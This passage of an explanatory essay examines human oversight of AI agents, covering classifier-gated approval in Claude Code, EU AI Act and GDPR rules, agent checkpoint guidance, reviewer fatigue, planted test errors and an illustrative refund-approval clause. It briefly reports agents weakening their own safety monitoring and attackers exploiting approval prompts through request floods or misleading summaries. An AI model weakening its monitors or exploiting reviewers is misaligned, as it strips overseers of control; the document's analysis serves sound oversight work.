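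By then, she may not have looked at the session for hours. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. A rare prompt may get more attention than the fiftieth in a row, but if most of these prompts are false alarms, users may learn to approve them without thinking too. They may also be out of practice at reading commands, and people who started with auto mode may never have learned how. The tester experiment suggests that many users of manual approval had little of this skill to begin with, so the careful minority are most at risk of losing it.

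The trigger also responds only to actions that the classifier blocks. If the classifier wrongly allows a series of harmful actions, the count stays at zero and no one gets a prompt. Claude Code keeps a list of recently blocked actions, which can reveal false alarms but not misses. To find misses, an employer would need to audit a sample of the actions that auto mode allowed.

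## What rules for AI agents ask of human reviewers

An employer that audits the actions Claude Code's auto mode allows usually does so by choice, but some laws and official guidelines set duties for people who oversee AI systems. Most of these rules require an organization to have a capable reviewer but don't require evidence that the reviewer catches bad decisions.

### What the EU will require from 2027

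The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies its main oversight duties only to "high-risk" systems. These include software used for hiring, credit scoring or deciding who gets public benefits, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that screens job applicants would usually fall under these rules, but one that writes ordinary business software would not.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's text as amended in July 2026, requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output.

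Making reviewers aware of automation bias is a weak safeguard against it. One AI user in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues said the problem was discipline, not awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A provider can show a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many cases each reviewer must finish in a day.

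The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the employers and other organizations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time, though the article sets no limit on workload. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short for errors that take years to surface, like the missing thyroid alerts in Boston.

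The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. If the two people do work separately, this avoids the problem of two signers each relying on the other.

The AI Act therefore requires reviewers to be present and properly equipped. Article 14 requires systems that people can oversee "effectively", so a regulator might ask for proof that reviewers catch errors, but neither article requires a test of this. Technical standards could add one. The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because these standards were late, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

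According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules apply to the listed high-risk uses from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than first planned, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028, a year later. The amendments that delayed the rules also softened a duty that also covers companies using coding agents. These companies must now take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about it.

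### When a person's involvement counts

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, an older EU law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a specific law authorizes. Under the first two, the person can still demand that a human intervene and contest the decision.

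The word "solely" suggests that an organization could avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender in Germany had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. But the German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

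The CJEU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a "determining role" in granting credit. Otherwise, the scoring agency could avoid the rules by describing its work as preparation, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

The ruling depends on how much the software influences the decision, so having an employee at the end of the process is not enough to show that a person decided. But it does not require evidence that review works or set a standard for how closely a person must look. The rate at which employees follow the software does not reliably show how carefully they review, because bank employees who studied every application might still refuse nearly everyone with a low score if the scores were accurate. To show that its employees really decide, a bank would need records of what they examined and of cases where they departed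 from the score. A European insurer whose doctors signed denials in batches, as Cigna's did, would probably have no such records.

### Guidance written for agents

In 2026, Singapore published a voluntary framework for organizations that deploy AI agents. It calls on them to set checkpoints at which a person must approve the agent's next action (described in Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). High stakes, an irreversible action, unusual behavior by the agent, or a limit set by the user can trigger a checkpoint. For example, an agent would have to stop before deleting a customer database or if it suddenly began sending a hundred times its usual number of emails.

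The checkpoint rule requires a reviewer to be present when review matters most, which is more practical than requiring approval of every action. But an organization could follow the rule and still have a reviewer who approves everything.

Bengio and colleagues add that organizations should use data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval. This evidence is about the agent rather than the reviewer, but the two are hard to separate, because a faulty agent can build up a clean record and be given more freedom if reviewers approve by reflex. Their report's principle on human oversight also gives no matching condition for tightening approval again. The factory switching rules make that tightening automatic, and Meta's RADAR partly provides for it by pausing uses that cause incidents.

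The report gives more specific advice on stopping agents. It says the controls should run where the agent cannot tamper with them. OpenAI reported in 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute has found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

An operator can stop an agent in stages. Bengio and colleagues describe a "containment ladder" from IBM, in which the operator first limits how often the agent can use its tools, then cuts off its access to sensitive resources, and shuts it down only in critical cases. The first step would also help an organization restore review, because it could slow the agent to a pace that reviewers can follow.

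### Whether oversight rules can do harm

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people cannot do what such policies expect of them. Green argued that the policies therefore legitimize flawed systems. Officials can justify adopting a doubtful algorithm by saying that a person will supervise it, and the agency and its supplier can then avoid responsibility for any harm it causes.

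Robodebt fits this argument because officials counted on internal reviews and appeals to deal with wrong debts. GMAC's apology for the actions of a "robo-signer" fits it too.

Green would make the agency justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review that case before the agency could go ahead. GAO imposed a similar burden when it rejected GSA's first plan for auditing fewer utility bills. But advance approval is a reliable check only if the people giving it have the relevant information. An Australian cabinet committee approved Robodebt from a proposal that left out the new way of calculating debts.

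One reply to Green is that oversight does not have to be the only safeguard. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the AI Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data governance, accuracy and cybersecurity. Article 14 treats oversight as especially important for risks that remain despite these requirements. This answers part of the criticism, although the EU has postponed the other requirements too.

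Another reply is that people need someone who can hear their objections. The Australian tribunal members who rejected debts based on averaged income did this well. But they were examining individual cases that people had contested, so their record supports a right of appeal more than it supports routine sign-off.

Mitchell and colleagues share much of Green's doubt about reviewers but are more hopeful that reviewers can do better. They think people oversee agents badly partly because developers and employers give them so little help.

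### More agents than a reviewer can follow

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a failure they call "oversight saturation" in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department. Agents act too fast and on too large a scale for the people overseeing them to keep up, and each additional agent adds to the load. Reviewers begin to trust the output too much, approve by reflex and stop engaging, and eventually they may lose the skill to judge it. This can happen long before a serious failure gets through, so a clean record does not rule it out.

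A reviewer who needs three minutes per request can handle 20 an hour. Two agents that each make ten requests an hour take up all her time, and ten such agents leave her 36 seconds per request.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer, based on how risky the actions are. The organization would track the age of the queue, the time spent on each request and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. If the load exceeded the limit, the organization would have to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. ASTM's rules similarly protect factory customers by holding back goods until inspectors are ready.

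They also propose a test in which experienced people re-examine some past decisions with ample time, and the organization compares the results with what reviewers catch at normal working speed. The difference is an estimate of how many errors reviewers miss because they are rushed, though it leaves out errors that even a careful reviewer would not recognize.

When several agents share a job, the reasons for an action may be scattered across their logs. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct a finished job and explain where someone could have intervened. A reviewer who cannot do this afterward probably could not have judged the job while it was running.

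These recommendations come closer than any of the other guidance to requiring evidence that review works. They are not binding, and the report does not measure how much they improve detection.

### Tracking reviewers and keeping them in practice

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organizations track how long reviews take and how often reviewers disagree with an agent. Reviewers may be paying less attention if they work faster while their approval rate stays the same, or if they spend no more time when the work becomes more complex. Disagreeing with the agent less often may be another sign.

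Neither measure is enough by itself. People may also disagree with the agent less because it has improved. Review time is most informative when it is very short, since no one can examine a medical claim in 1.2 seconds. A ten-minute review may include time spent on something else. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better. They also warn that tracking reviewers this way is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff performance.

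Proposals for limiting reviewers' fatigue and preserving their skill include breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular work without AI. The Polish doctors' unaided detection rate fell even though they often worked without the software, and the reasons remain uncertain. An employer should therefore measure unaided performance instead of assuming that regular work without AI protects it.

Mitchell and colleagues would also assign reviewers who have the expertise to judge the output and do not benefit from its approval. The second condition would often exclude the developer who ran the agent, though she may be the only person who understands the task. A small team might therefore have to choose between an independent reviewer and a knowledgeable one.

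Another proposal is for reviewers to record their own decision before they see the agent's. This keeps the agent's answer from influencing them and leaves a record for auditors. It also takes about as long as doing the work without an agent, so it is better suited to a sample of cases than to every case.

Weak review may also affect how future agents behave, because developers often train AI systems on people's approval. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if tired users approve anything that sounds confident, training could reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would weaken review further. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and call for research to test their proposals.

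### Planting errors among an agent's requests

Both papers recommend planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, switch tasks or be retrained, much as airport screeners who score low on projected threat images must take remedial training.

A score on planted errors shows how well a reviewer finds that kind of error. Evidence that planting also improves detection of real errors is mixed. It helped the students Becker and colleagues tested, mainly with the kind of target planted more often, but in breast screening it did not improve sensitivity over double screening. For agents, the best evidence so far is that Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6 percent of planted commands, but that experiment was designed to measure their performance, not improve it. If the only errors an organization plants are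 attempts to delete files, its reviewers may therefore become good at noticing deletions but no better at noticing a leaked password.

An organization that plants dangerous requests to test its reviewers may need more of them than it expects. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 requests a month, five of them dangerous. Planting 50 more dangerous requests raises their share from 0.5 percent to about 5 percent, so she sees them often enough to keep looking. If she catches 30 of the 50, her true catch rate is probably between 46 and 72 percent. If the organization planted only ten and she caught six, the range would be 31 to 83 percent, too wide to be of much use.

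The organization must also make sure that a planted error does no harm if the reviewer misses it. A company that plants a faulty payment or code change needs a way to block it after a reviewer approves it.

### How many approvals to keep

Human approval delays work and can create false assurance, and automated checks are sometimes much better at spotting danger. Bengio and colleagues report that Microsoft argued, in response to a US government consultation, that people should review only the actions with a higher impact or more uncertainty. They also cite Google DeepMind researchers who expect attackers to exploit approval prompts, either by wearing reviewers down with requests or by showing them harmless-looking summaries. Unnecessary prompts make it easier to wear reviewers down.

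Some people argue that oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems become better aligned with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this argument depends on advances no one has yet demonstrated, and that even a well-made agent will sometimes fail because its users want conflicting things.

The first reason to keep people involved is accountability. Reid and colleagues point out that an AI system cannot be punished or made to answer for its actions. A person can, but holding reviewers responsible is fair only if they had the time, information and authority to refuse.

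People may also recognize a kind of failure that the automated check's designers did not anticipate, but only if they are paying attention. Anthropic's testers rarely stopped the commands that its software missed. Finally, an organization that stops making decisions by hand will lose people who know how to make them. Reid and colleagues recommend reserving a share of decisions for people, partly to maintain those skills.

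An organization can address all of these arguments without asking a person to approve every action, provided that reviewers have time to examine each request and people still decide some ordinary cases themselves.

### An illustrative clause for small refunds

The following clause is an illustration, not taken from any law or company policy. It is for a retailer whose AI agent issues about 10,000 refunds a month, or about 476 per working day. Normally, about 0.5 percent of the refunds are wrong, and an employee needs three minutes to check one.

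1. The agent may issue refunds of up to $50 without approval. An employee must approve any larger refund, and any refund to an account other than the one that paid.
2. The financial controller owns this rule and can suspend it at any time. The head of customer service, whose costs the agent reduces, cannot overrule the controller.
3. Each month, an auditor compares 300 randomly chosen refunds with the original orders and payments, without seeing the agent's reasons.
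4. If the auditor finds five or more wrong refunds in a month, employees must approve every refund from the next working day. They must also do so after any change to the agent's model or instructions. If the agent issues more than 700 refunds in a day, it stops until an employee has found out why.
5. Refunds can go out without approval again once employees have found no more than 15 wrong ones among 2,000 in a row and the controller agrees in writing.
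6. The company keeps four employees trained to approve refunds. Each decides at least 40 a month without seeing the agent's recommendation. When the agent's refunds need approval, it may not propose more than these employees can check at three minutes each.
7. The rule expires after 12 months unless the controller renews it and publishes the audit results to staff.

At the normal error rate, the auditor would find five or more errors in about 2 percent of months, so false alarms would be rare. If the error rate rose to 2 percent, the audit would bring review back within one month about 72 percent of the time and within two months about 92 percent. These figures assume that the auditor recognizes every error. An auditor who noticed only 60 percent of them would trigger review in the first month 29 percent of the time, so the controller should plant errors in the audit sample as well.

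At ten minutes per refund, the audit would take 50 hours a month, and the employees' practice would take another eight hours. Checking every refund would take 500 hours. The four employees could do that if each spent about six hours a day on it, so their managers would have to agree in advance which other work to postpone.
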